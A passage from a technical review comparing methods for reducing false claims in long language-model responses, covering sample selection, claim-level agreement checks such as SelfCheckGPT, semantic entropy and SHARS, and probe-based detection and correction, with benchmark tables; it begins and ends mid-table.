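| Response selected by its claims' scores | 58.2% | 6.6 | 66.5% | 6.5 |
| Response rewritten from endorsed claims | 67.7% | 4.8 | 73.1% | 4.9 |

USC did not significantly change precision for either model. Replacing it with a method that selected a response by scoring its claims raised precision by 4.7 points for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger one, though the user still received one of the original responses. Using the same scores to recombine claims added another 9.5 and 6.6 points, respectively. About a third of the total gain over a single sample came from selection and two-thirds from recombination.

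When the researchers simply had each model revise its own response, precision fell by 0.6 points for the smaller model and rose by 1.8 for the larger one, so a second attempt at writing does not explain the gain from recombination. Recombination also needed few samples. Recombining only two responses brought the 70B model to 70.4%, compared with 66.5% from selecting one response out of ten.

However, if errors were independent, a perfect scorer choosing among ten such biographies would raise precision to about 72% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one, which is more than rewriting achieved. Selection by endorsement achieved only about a quarter of that gain for the smaller model and a fifth for the larger one, though stable errors would make the true limit lower. The experiment mainly shows that a weak signal helps more when software applies it to individual claims than when software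 averages it over a whole response, and it doesn't show how well a much better scorer would do.

The same study offers some support for the predicted effect of length. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the models' responses had only about five claims each. For the smaller model, selection raised precision by 6.0 points and rewriting by 7.6. For the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 6.6 points. Selection therefore achieved 70% to 80% of the gain from rewriting, compared with a third on biographies of 17 to 20 claims.

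On TriviaQA, the share of responses containing the right answer hardly changed. For the smaller model, it rose from 70.0% to 70.7% with rewriting, while precision rose from 57.4% to 65.0%. Nearly all of the benefit was in the claims around the answer, which a test of final answers would not have measured.

### Rating the steps apart from the answer

Wang, Song and colleagues also checked whether selection improves the reasoning in maths solutions. They gave GSM8K problems to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, and had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in its solutions on a ten-point scale. They averaged the ratings separately for solutions with right final answers and solutions with wrong ones.

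| Method | Accuracy | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 68.4% | 9.87 | 3.65 |
| USC | 71.6% | 9.86 | 3.90 |
| Majority vote | 80.3% | 9.87 | 3.96 |
| Self-endorsement | 80.8% | 9.87 | 4.08 |

Explanations that came with right answers were no better after selection, but they had almost no room to improve, because in grade-school maths wrong steps seldom lead to the right number. A right answer to a factual question can more easily come with false statements, as in the earlier example of a correct answer about Albany that included two wrong population figures.

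The small rise among wrong solutions is hard to interpret. Each method leaves a different set of problems unsolved, so the ratings may have risen because the problems changed rather than because the reasoning improved. GPT-4 may also have rated a solution lower simply because its answer was wrong.

### Voting on each next token

Self-endorsement needs many calls to the model because it compares every claim with every other response. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines samples without extracting claims. It first draws k responses, then runs k copies of the model in parallel, each given the question, one of the responses, and an instruction to answer the question again.

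The copies write one new response together. At every step, each copy assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software chooses

argmax over v of Σ log p(v | question, response j, text so far), with the sum running over j = 1 to k.

It adds the chosen token to the text of every copy and repeats the process. Each copy tends to give a higher probability to tokens that fit the response in its prompt, so the new text tends to contain what the samples have in common.

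Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so unlike in a simple majority vote, one copy can nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. Suppose two of three copies give one year a probability of 0.6 and another year 0.3, while the third copy gives them 0.01 and 0.5. If each year is a single token, the products are 0.0036 and 0.045, so the second year wins even though two of the three copies gave the first a higher probability.

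Cheng and colleagues compared this method with USC and both versions of self-endorsement, using six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their hardest test used 120 LongFact prompts, which often led to responses of over a thousand tokens. The table shows each model's precision at temperature 0 and how many points it rose or fell with each method.

| Model | Temperature 0 | USC | Selected by claims' scores | Rewritten from endorsed claims | Integrative Decoding |
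|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 88.1% | −1.6 | +0.1 | −2.9 | +0.9 |
| LLaMA3 | 90.0% | −0.3 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| Mistral2 | 91.2% | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2 | 90.0% | −2.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma2 | 95.7% | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| GLM4 | 87.2% | −1.3 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

USC lowered precision for all six models, while Integrative Decoding raised it. Selecting a whole response by its claims' scores also raised precision for every model, by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for Integrative Decoding and 0.3 for rewriting. On precision alone, these results do not show that recombining responses works better than selecting one with a decent scorer.

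The methods differed much more in how many true claims they kept. Recall was measured against a target of 128 true claims. Integrative Decoding raised it by an average of 6.4 points, while selection by claims' scores lowered it by 1.6. Rewriting from endorsed claims cut recall by 17 to 23 points for LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Mistral2, and by 13 to 16 for the other three models. One likely reason is that long responses to the same prompt mention different facts. A true claim that appears in only one sample is not endorsed, so rewriting leaves it out.

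The results for rewriting also differ between the two studies. In the first, rewriting raised the precision of LLaMA2-7B by 14.5 points on biographies. In the second, it lowered the same model's LongFact precision by 2.9 points and had almost no effect on a test that asked for five achievements of a computer scientist. The studies used different tasks and checkers, and probably different settings. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of judge, evidence source and recall target each changed factuality scores more than any of the training methods they compared. It is therefore safer to compare methods within one study than across studies.

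USC was at some disadvantage on LongFact. It chose among only four responses, because more would not have fit in many models' context, while Integrative Decoding used 16. The models also often failed to follow the USC prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that they tended to pick the first sample. LLaMA2's choices scored 0.605 for agreement with the other samples, compared with 0.609 for a sample drawn without any selection. A poor result for USC is therefore weak evidence against other ways of selecting a response.

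### Short answers compared with long ones

On TruthfulQA's short answers, USC made five of the six models more truthful, by 1.7 to 3.4 points, and made LLaMA2 less truthful by 4.4. Integrative Decoding improved all six, by 3.7 to 10.0 points.

The models made far more errors on TruthfulQA than on LongFact, so it is fairer to compare the share of errors each method removed. Averaged over the six models, USC reduced errors by about 4% on TruthfulQA but increased them by about 10% on LongFact. Integrative Decoding removed a similar share on both tests, 16% of the errors in TruthfulQA's short answers and 15% of those in LongFact's long ones, though most errors remained.

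Selection by claims' scores removed about 5% of the errors on TruthfulQA and 13% on LongFact. The simple model of independent errors suggests the opposite, that selection should remove a smaller share of errors when responses are longer. But the two tests differ in more than length. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, so many of its errors are probably stable.

The finer methods also differ in speed. With four samples per question on TruthfulQA, Integrative Decoding took about 11 times as long per token as a single response, and USC about nine times. Selection by endorsement took 82 times as long, and rewriting 71 times.

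### A better way to find the most typical response

If USC often fails to find the most consistent sample, a better selector might make whole-response selection work. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) describes one of the best selectors. The selector adds six special tokens to the end of each response and uses the model's internal activations at those tokens as a numerical summary. Training adjusts only these tokens, so that summaries are similar when responses give the same answer and dissimilar when they don't. It then returns the response whose summary is most similar to the others, with extra weight on close matches.

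Latent Self-Consistency matched an ordinary majority vote on six sets of short questions. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.3% with one sample, 72.2% with a majority vote over ten samples and 72.3% with Latent Self-Consistency. The method added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for USC.

Latent Self-Consistency also nearly solved the problem of finding the majority among free-text answers. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 grouped each question's ten responses and identified the largest group. Latent Self-Consistency chose a response from that group 93.0% of the time, compared with 81.0% for USC and 73.7% for a random sample from Llama-3.1-8B.

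Yet the answers were only slightly more truthful. The share of truthful answers was 39.9% for one sample, 44.2% for USC and 43.5% for Latent Self-Consistency. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 48.0%, 50.6% and 48.8%. Finding the majority answer more reliably did not help much because that answer was so often wrong.

On other long outputs, the gains were usually small. Llama-3.1-8B solved 57.9% of one set of programming problems, up from 54.5%, and its news summaries became slightly more similar to the reference summaries. The study is good evidence that choosing a whole response can match voting on short answers. It did not score any text claim by claim, so it does not show how many false claims remain in the long responses chosen this way.

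In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) found an even sharper difference between maths and prose. Their method groups samples by meaning and returns the most typical member of the largest group. On 200 competition problems, choosing among 32 samples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 59% to 67.5%. On 80 questions that needed prose answers, nearly all from TruthfulQA, neither this method nor USC had a measurable effect on a quality score from 1 to 10.

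On open-ended prompts, where the gain was at most 0.3 points, nearly all the samples fell into one group. All 64 responses to "Should I buy a horse?" began the same way and differed only in which considerations they listed. At the default temperature, the largest group contained a median of 97% of the samples. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 made the samples more varied but lowered their quality by 0.8 points, far more than selection gained back.

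Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the samples give a selector almost nothing to choose between, which is too strong a conclusion for factual errors. Their measure compares whole responses, and they acknowledge that it can group texts that share a template but differ in substance. It would probably count two biographies with the same structure but different birth dates as the same response, while a method that works on individual claims could still use the difference.

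### Making doubtful claims less specific

The comparisons so far used models from 2025 or earlier. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, with a claim-level method that edits a single response. They call it Selective Abstraction. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a response and splits it into claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
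3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and scores those too. The software keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
4. The model turns the remaining claims back into continuous text.

Because an error rate alone would reward vagueness, Goren and colleagues also measured how much information the text kept. They counted how many entities in Wikidata, a public database, fit each claim. With n for the number that fit and M for the number of entities of that type,

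information = 1 − log n / log M.

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The claim that someone was born in London therefore carries 0.39 units of information, and the claim that they were born in England carries 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

For GPT-5.2, making claims vaguer worked better than deleting them. Averaged across different amounts of retained information, its error rate on FActScore's biographies was 36% lower than with deletion. On LongFact it was 11% lower.

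The baseline closest to self-consistency samples five responses and has the model write one that is as specific as possible while agreeing with all of them. The table shows how many percentage points lower Selective Abstraction's error rate was when both methods kept the same amount of information.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7 | 30.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 19.4 |
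| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 36.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 25.3 | 25.6 |

Selective Abstraction did better in every case, and the gap was wider on LongFact for all five models. But the baseline seems to have been weak. The 30.7-point gap means that at least 30.7% of GPT-5.2's claims had no support in the combined response, a very high rate for such a model. Other researchers designed the baseline for short answers, and Goren and colleagues adapted it to long text. The baseline also rewrites the samples instead of selecting one, and none of the study's other six baselines returned one of several samples unchanged. The results therefore support working on claims, but the study didn't compare that approach directly with best-of-N.

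Selective Abstraction also has to give up a lot of information to reach a low error rate with a weak model. In one biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey, written by Qwen3-4B Thinking, 59% of the claims were unsupported. A confidence threshold of 95 reduced this to 46% and kept 74% of the information. A threshold of 99 reduced it to 18% but kept only 28%. Even that version wrongly states that the Oakland Raiders chose him 14th in the 2009 draft, when he was the seventh pick. The method relies on the model's own confidence, so an error the model is confident about can pass any threshold.

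### The missing test of best-of-N

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to draw several long responses, return the one that a dedicated factuality scorer rates highest, and count the false claims left in it. Selection by endorsement comes closest, but it relies on agreement between samples instead of evidence. A scorer that checked claims against search results could also detect errors that recur across samples, and might choose much better responses.

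Other recent work tests parts of this. The benchmark by Huang, He and colleagues has reward models choose the best of four responses, each at least 200 tokens long. A choice counts as correct if it matches a preference label, so a reward model can get full credit for choosing a response that contains errors. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses best-of-32 against hallucination, but its scorer chooses among 32 attempts to fix one doubtful claim, not among 32 full responses.

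## Using agreement between samples on single sentences and claims

Several methods apply the idea behind voting to one sentence or claim at a time. No two sampled biographies of Afonso II match as a whole, so a vote can't choose between them, but software can compare just the birth years and count the nine in twenty that give 1185. The earliest methods only flag likely errors, while later ones also use agreement between samples to decide what goes into the response.

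### Agreement as a sign of error

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared each sentence of a response with 20 other samples for the same prompt. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sentence and one sample and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With x(i, n) for the result of checking sentence i against sample n, the sentence's score is

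S(i) = (1/N) × Σ x(i, n), with the sum running over n = 1 to N.

A sentence that five of the 20 samples support, and the rest do not, scores 0.75.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The paper measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that contain an error, as the detector goes from flagging very few sentences to flagging all of them. Random flagging scores 73 out of 100, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4. A harder test was to find the entirely false sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not wholly invented. On this test, random flagging scored 29.7, the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 38.9, and SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2.

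The first few samples provide most of the useful information. The correlation between a passage's average score and the human labels was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. But a sentence can mix true and false claims, and a sample that never mentions a fact counts against that fact just as one that contradicts it does.

Semantic entropy, which Tan and colleagues found so weak on self-consistent errors, avoids part of this problem by asking the model about the fact directly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. With p(c) for the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

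H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum running over all groups.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with five responses about whether a bank's profit rose. Four confirm the rise and one contradicts it, so

H = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.50.

H is 0 if all five answers agree and log 5, or 1.61, if all five differ. H doesn't depend on which group is right, so four matching wrong answers and one right one also give 0.50.

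Semantic entropy scored 0.790 at telling wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of model and task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Entropy computed from the wording alone scored 0.691.

Longer texts need an extra step because a model regenerating a sentence of a biography may write about the person's family one time and profession the next. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers plus the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

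The software can wrongly count answers as disagreeing when they differ only in detail. In one case, some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, changed the grouping method and also reworded the question between samples. They report better detection than strong baselines on two sets of short questions.

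### Choosing each sentence before writing the next

A detector leaves the false sentence in the text. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, put agreement to work during writing with a method called Sample & Select:

1. Sample five candidates for the next sentence.
2. Reject any candidate without a subject and a verb.
3. For each word in a candidate, count how many of the five candidates contain it. The candidate's score is the average of these counts.
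4. Add the candidate with the highest score to the text, and sample five candidates for the following sentence.

Suppose that three of five candidates are "Afonso was born in 1185", one is "Afonso was born in 1186" and one is "Afonso married Urraca of Castile". "Afonso" appears in all five, "was", "born" and "in" in four, and "1185" in three, so the first sentence scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3) / 5 = 4.0. The sentence with the wrong year scores 3.6. The sentence about the marriage is true but scores only 1.8, because no other candidate mentions the marriage.

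Malon and Zhu tested the method on summaries of 175 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The table shows scores from SummaC, an automatic check of whether the article supports the summary. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step. For the SelfCheckGPT row, they chose each sentence using that method's simplest score, which is based on word counts.

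| Method | Llama 2, CNN/DM | Llama 2, XSum | Mistral, CNN/DM | Mistral, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.447 | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.413 |
| Beam search | 0.474 | 0.386 | 0.447 | 0.420 |
| SelfCheckGPT score | 0.550 | 0.425 | 0.417 | 0.382 |
| Sentences picked from finished responses | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.476 | 0.451 |
| Sample & Select | 0.619 | 0.522 | 0.505 | 0.474 |

These gains are probably smaller than they look. On a second automatic measure, which generates questions about the summary and compares the answers with the article, beam search scored higher than Sample & Select in three of the four columns. Human raters found no error in 74.7% of Llama 2's sentences on CNN/Daily Mail with Sample & Select, against 69.0% with beam search. On XSum the figures were nearly equal, at 74.1% and 73.9%.

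The test did not measure recall of facts. The closest measure, word overlap with a reference summary, hardly changed (0.337 against 0.338 at temperature 0 for Llama 2 on CNN/Daily Mail). The test also concerns faithfulness to an article the model can read, so it is weak evidence about biographies written from memory.

### Merging the claims that many samples share

Sample & Select can only use facts that come up as candidates for the same sentence. Atomic Self-Consistency, from Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, collects them from anywhere in 50 complete responses:

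1. Split every response into sentences, which stand in for claims because splitting further would cost too much.
2. Cluster sentences with similar meanings, using numerical summaries from a small language model.
3. Discard clusters with fewer sentences than a threshold.
4. Take the longest sentence from each remaining cluster and have the model merge these into a new response.

When the response is a list, each item counts as a claim. The software groups items by spelling, and the items it keeps form the final list.

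The size of a cluster takes the place of the many separate comparisons that self-endorsement needs.

The clearest results come from two question sets whose answers are long lists, QAMPARI (1,000 questions) and QUEST (1,727), because both precision and recall can be scored against a reference list. The table gives ChatGPT's results in percent.

| Method | QAMPARI precision | QAMPARI recall | QUEST precision | QUEST recall |
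|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 21.4 | 13.8 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| One response, rare items removed | 24.2 | 12.5 | 14.7 | 5.7 |
| USC, model picks a response | 20.9 | 13.4 | 11.9 | 6.2 |
| Response with the highest total cluster size | 20.7 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 23.0 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Merged after a Wikipedia check | 13.4 | 29.8 | 7.9 | 17.3 |

Atomic Self-Consistency improves both precision and recall over a single response, whereas removing items alone cannot raise recall. However, most of its gain in recall on QAMPARI did not require merging responses. Choosing the single response with the largest total cluster size, a rule that favours long lists, raised recall from 13.8% to 19.2%. Merging added only 1.3 points more, along with 2.3 points of precision. On QUEST, merging accounted for more than half of the gain in recall.

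The last row uses evidence instead of cluster size and produces a list of about 40 items with low precision. This is only a weak reason to reject using evidence in general, because the checker was lenient and accepted an item if any one of five retrieved passages supported it.

On two sets of questions with prose answers, the scores measure only recall. For ASQA's ambiguous questions, merging raised the share of reference answers that appeared in ChatGPT's response from 37.1% to 44.1%, while choosing a whole response by cluster size gave 39.1%. For ELI5, a set of how and why questions from Reddit, merging raised the share of reference claims from 18.7% to 21.4%. But the merged responses were 80% longer on ASQA and 57% longer on ELI5, and nobody counted the false claims in the added text.

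Agreement also contributed little on ASQA. Merging the same number of randomly chosen clusters reached 42.6%, so five and a half of the seven points came from pooling different samples. On QAMPARI, choosing clusters at random gave only about half the precision and recall of Atomic Self-Consistency. ChatGPT hallucinated more on those questions, so the choice of items to keep mattered.

### Rejecting a doubtful sentence and writing on

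Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, combined claim-level checking with sentence-by-sentence writing. They call the method Segment-wise Hallucination Rejection Sampling, or SHARS. It works with any detector, and they used a modified version of semantic entropy. An online summary of the study, Paper Notes' *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, describes these steps:

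1. The model writes the next sentence and splits it into claims, each paired with the person or thing it is about.
2. For each claim, the model writes questions and samples several answers to each. If the average semantic entropy is above a threshold, the claim fails.
3. If every claim passes, the sentence stays. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those claims. If none pass, the software discards the sentence and the model tries another.
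4. If a fixed number of sentences in a row fail completely, the response ends there.

The last step lets the method abstain from the whole question or stop partway through a biography. The modifications in the first two steps address false alarms by naming the person, so that a question isn't ambiguous, and by asking for every valid answer, so that several correct answers don't look like disagreement. On biographies, the modified detector scored 0.729 at telling false claims from true ones, compared with 0.662 for ordinary semantic entropy.

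Paper Notes gives these results for Qwen3-32B on FActScore's biographies. The two SHARS rows are settings that favour information and precision.

| Method | Prompts answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-endorsement | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
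| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Two other baselines, DoLa and ChatProtect, reached 53.1% and 54.4%. The number of supported facts, used here to measure recall, rose while the number of unsupported facts fell by half or more. Deleting claims could not have increased the number of supported facts. The method replaces a rejected sentence with another attempt, so the space goes to facts with higher model confidence.

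Refusals explain some of the gain in precision, since the model probably declines to write about the people it knows least. But they can't explain most of it. Even if the single-response method had zero precision on every extra prompt that the first SHARS setting refused, leaving those prompts out would raise its average only from 52.4% to about 56%. The same calculation for the second setting gives about 63%. FActScore normally leaves refused prompts out of its counts of supported facts. If these counts do too, the second setting gives about 9.1 supported facts per prompt asked, slightly fewer than the 9.7 from a single response.

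Rewriting mixed sentences was essential. When the method discarded them instead, precision rose from 69.4% to 73.5%, but the share of prompts answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4%.

### Whether early rejection stops errors from spreading

Rejecting errors early should help most where one false claim leads to others, which Zhang and colleagues called hallucination snowballing. If a model writing a biography has just named Urraca of Castile as Afonso's mother, it may name her father as his grandfather in the next sentence. Rejecting the first claim immediately would keep the model from building on it, but deleting it after the model has finished would leave the claim about the grandfather in place.

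A rough estimate of the benefit follows from Chakrabarti's figures for Qwen3-8B's mixed responses, in which 50% of claims were false after a false claim and 29% after a true one. If that pattern held throughout a long response, the overall share of false claims, x, would satisfy

x = 0.50 × x + 0.29 × (1 − x),

which gives x = 0.37. A perfect detector that rejected each false claim before the model wrote the next would lower the error rate of newly written claims from 37% to 29%. So even if the whole difference is cause and effect, breaking the chain prevents about a fifth of the errors, and the detector has to catch the rest one at a time.

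Another reason to act early is that a detector based on agreement has its best chance at the first false claim in a run. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on first ones. These later claims were also nearly four times as common, so if the detector misses the first, others that are harder to detect are likely to follow.

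Chakrabarti also intervened after the first false claim. A larger model processed the text as the smaller one generated it. Where their predictions diverged too far, the software reduced the probability of tokens on which the gap between the models was unusual. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the response. Later errors are therefore preventable, but the larger model's predictions steered the later text directly. The first error stayed in the text, so the experiment does not measure the effect of removing it.

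The SHARS results are also only indirect evidence that errors accumulate. Li and colleagues present the method as a way to stop this accumulation, and the higher precision fits that explanation. But SHARS removes doubtful claims, rewrites sentences, tries new ones and sometimes refuses to answer, all of which would raise precision even if errors never spread. A cleaner test would run the same detector once during writing and once on the finished text, then compare the claims it had not flagged.

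After SHARS rejects a sentence, it temporarily leaves that sentence in view while the model writes the next one, so that the model moves on to a new subject. With rewriting switched on, this gave a precision of 69.4%, compared with 64.8% for an alternative that relied on temperature to get a different sentence. This suggests that a false sentence in view does not do much harm to the next one. Without rewriting, however, the alternative had the higher precision, at 76.2% compared with 73.5%, though it also answered fewer prompts.

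Sample & Select makes a more relevant comparison. With Llama 2 on CNN/Daily Mail, picking sentences from finished responses scored 0.510, while letting the model continue from each chosen sentence scored 0.619. Part of this gain may come from coherence, because the fifth sentences of five separate summaries can be about different things. Rejecting false sentences early probably matters less in biographies, since a false first sentence did not measurably harm the rest in Zhao and colleagues' test.

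### The cost in model calls

For a response of eight sentences, about the average length in the SelfCheckGPT test, the costs compare roughly as follows.

| Method | Text the model writes | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 20 extra responses | 160 yes-or-no checks |
| Sample & Select | 40 candidate sentences | None |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 50 responses | One to merge the claims |
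| SHARS | The response and its rejected sentences | Questions and sampled answers for every claim |

Sample & Select generates the least text, about five times as much as a single response, provided the software stops each candidate at the end of its sentence. Thirukovalluru and colleagues count only two calls to the model for Atomic Self-Consistency, because one request can return all 50 responses, but the model still has to write them. Its results levelled off after about 20 samples, so a user could skip more than half of the 50.

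The number of answers SHARS samples is the number of claims times the questions per claim times the answers per question. Twenty claims with two questions each and five answers per question would take 200 short answers, not counting rejected sentences. Paper Notes puts the total computation at 10 to 50 times that of a single response. Self-endorsement needed two to three times as much computation as SHARS to reach the same precision.

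### Stable errors and rare truths

All of these methods accept a claim because the model repeats it, so they would probably also accept an error the model makes consistently, such as the wrong name for Afonso's mother. Farquhar acknowledged this limit of semantic entropy in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly argue that if a model were trained on faulty text, its consistent answers would show only that it had learned the text well.

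The SelfCheckGPT study partly measures what agreement misses. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the score on the harder detection test rose from 53.2 to 65.3, even though that paragraph could not have covered every fact in the passage. In the SHARS results, the 3.1 to 4.2 unsupported facts left in each response had also passed an agreement check. Some of them are presumably stable errors, and others may be true facts that the checker could not confirm.

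A second model can catch some of these errors during writing. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) compares the probabilities that the writing model and a larger reference model give to each short stretch of text. If the larger model's probability is too low relative to the smaller model's, the software tries other tokens and keeps those to which the larger model gives the highest probability. This can reject a false claim that the smaller model would repeat in every sample, unless the larger model also gives that claim a high probability.

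Filtering by agreement also discards true claims that few samples mention. In the Atomic Self-Consistency study, keeping every correct item from ChatGPT's 50 responses would have given a recall of 40.1% on QAMPARI, but the method reached 20.5%. A perfect filter would have reached 24.5% with just five responses. On ASQA, the method reached 44.1% out of a possible 56.1%. Lowering the agreement threshold recovers some of the missing items but lets in more false ones.

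## Training models to detect and correct individual claims

Checking a claim by agreement takes many extra samples and misses errors that the model repeats. A probe, the small classifier that Tan and colleagues used on self-consistent errors, uses activations the model already computes. Researchers have used probes to flag false claims as a model writes and to score its attempts to correct them.

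### How a probe detects a false claim

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With h(i) for the activations at token i, w for the weights and b for a constant,

p(i) = σ(w · h(i) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

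Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect false entities, such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities instead of claims because an entity occupies definite tokens in the text. Their method works like this:

1. A model answers prompts from LongFact and from LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large.
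2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labels each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels both count as hallucinated.
3. Training adjusts w and b so that tokens in hallucinated entities get high probabilities and all other tokens get low ones.
4. The score of an entity is the highest probability among its tokens.

Taking the highest probability helps because an entity is often only partly wrong. If a biography says that Afonso II was "born in 1186", only the last digits are wrong.

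On Llama-3.3-70B's long responses, the linear probe scored 0.87 at distinguishing false entities from true ones, where 0.5 is chance. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text scored 0.71. Adding small trainable components to the model's own layers raised the probe's score to 0.90. Probes trained on long responses also worked on short answers, but those trained on short answers did much worse on long responses.

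Claude's labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, a biography with 15 true entities and five false ones would get about four correct flags and 2.4 wrong ones. A probe can learn despite random mistakes, but it would also learn any mistake that Claude makes consistently, and a test that uses Claude's labels would not reveal those consistent mistakes.

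### Where probes are less reliable

A probe's probabilities can be wrong for a model that hallucinates more or less often than the models in its training data. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs a response and its source documents through a second model and applies a linear probe to that model's activations. These probes scored 0.88 to 0.89 at detecting hallucinated responses, compared with 0.66 for MiniCheck, a smaller model that gives a direct verdict. The probabilities were accurate at the average hallucination rate of 34.9%. But for two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time, the F1 score of the probe's flags was about 0.40, probably because of too many false alarms.

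Probes can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on lies told to please a user and on statements made after a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's activations. As evidence, it cites that probes generalise poorly and that models make some errors with high confidence. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the information is sometimes weak rather than missing, at least when probes are tested on questions like those in their training data.

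### Keep, retract or correct

Prasad and colleagues, at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, built a system around four probes on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. It works on one claim at a time:

1. The first probe locates each claim in the text.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the software asks the model to keep, retract or correct the flagged claim, and to write a short passage that does so.
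4. The third probe estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one. The fourth estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right statement.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

When the trained model answers a user, the software inserts the chosen passage right after the flagged claim, and the model continues from there. The user sees the false claim followed by its correction or retraction.

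To produce the training labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million claims from 76,849 responses and checked them using web search. It found 22.9% of them unsupported. When the software then asked the original Gemma about these unsupported claims, Gemma tried to correct 48%, kept 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions were right.

A model trained on these scores alone might learn to retract everything. A retraction could therefore earn at most about two-thirds of the maximum reward for a correction, and an adjustable penalty pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Unreadable passages had their reward reduced, and vague ones received none.

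The scoring probes used the activations of the original Gemma, which did not change during training, so the trained model could not earn a higher reward just by altering its own activations. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,000.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it used the best of 32 attempts at each flagged claim. The counts below are averages over three runs, calculated from the study's full results.

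| Stage | False claims per response | Points of the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
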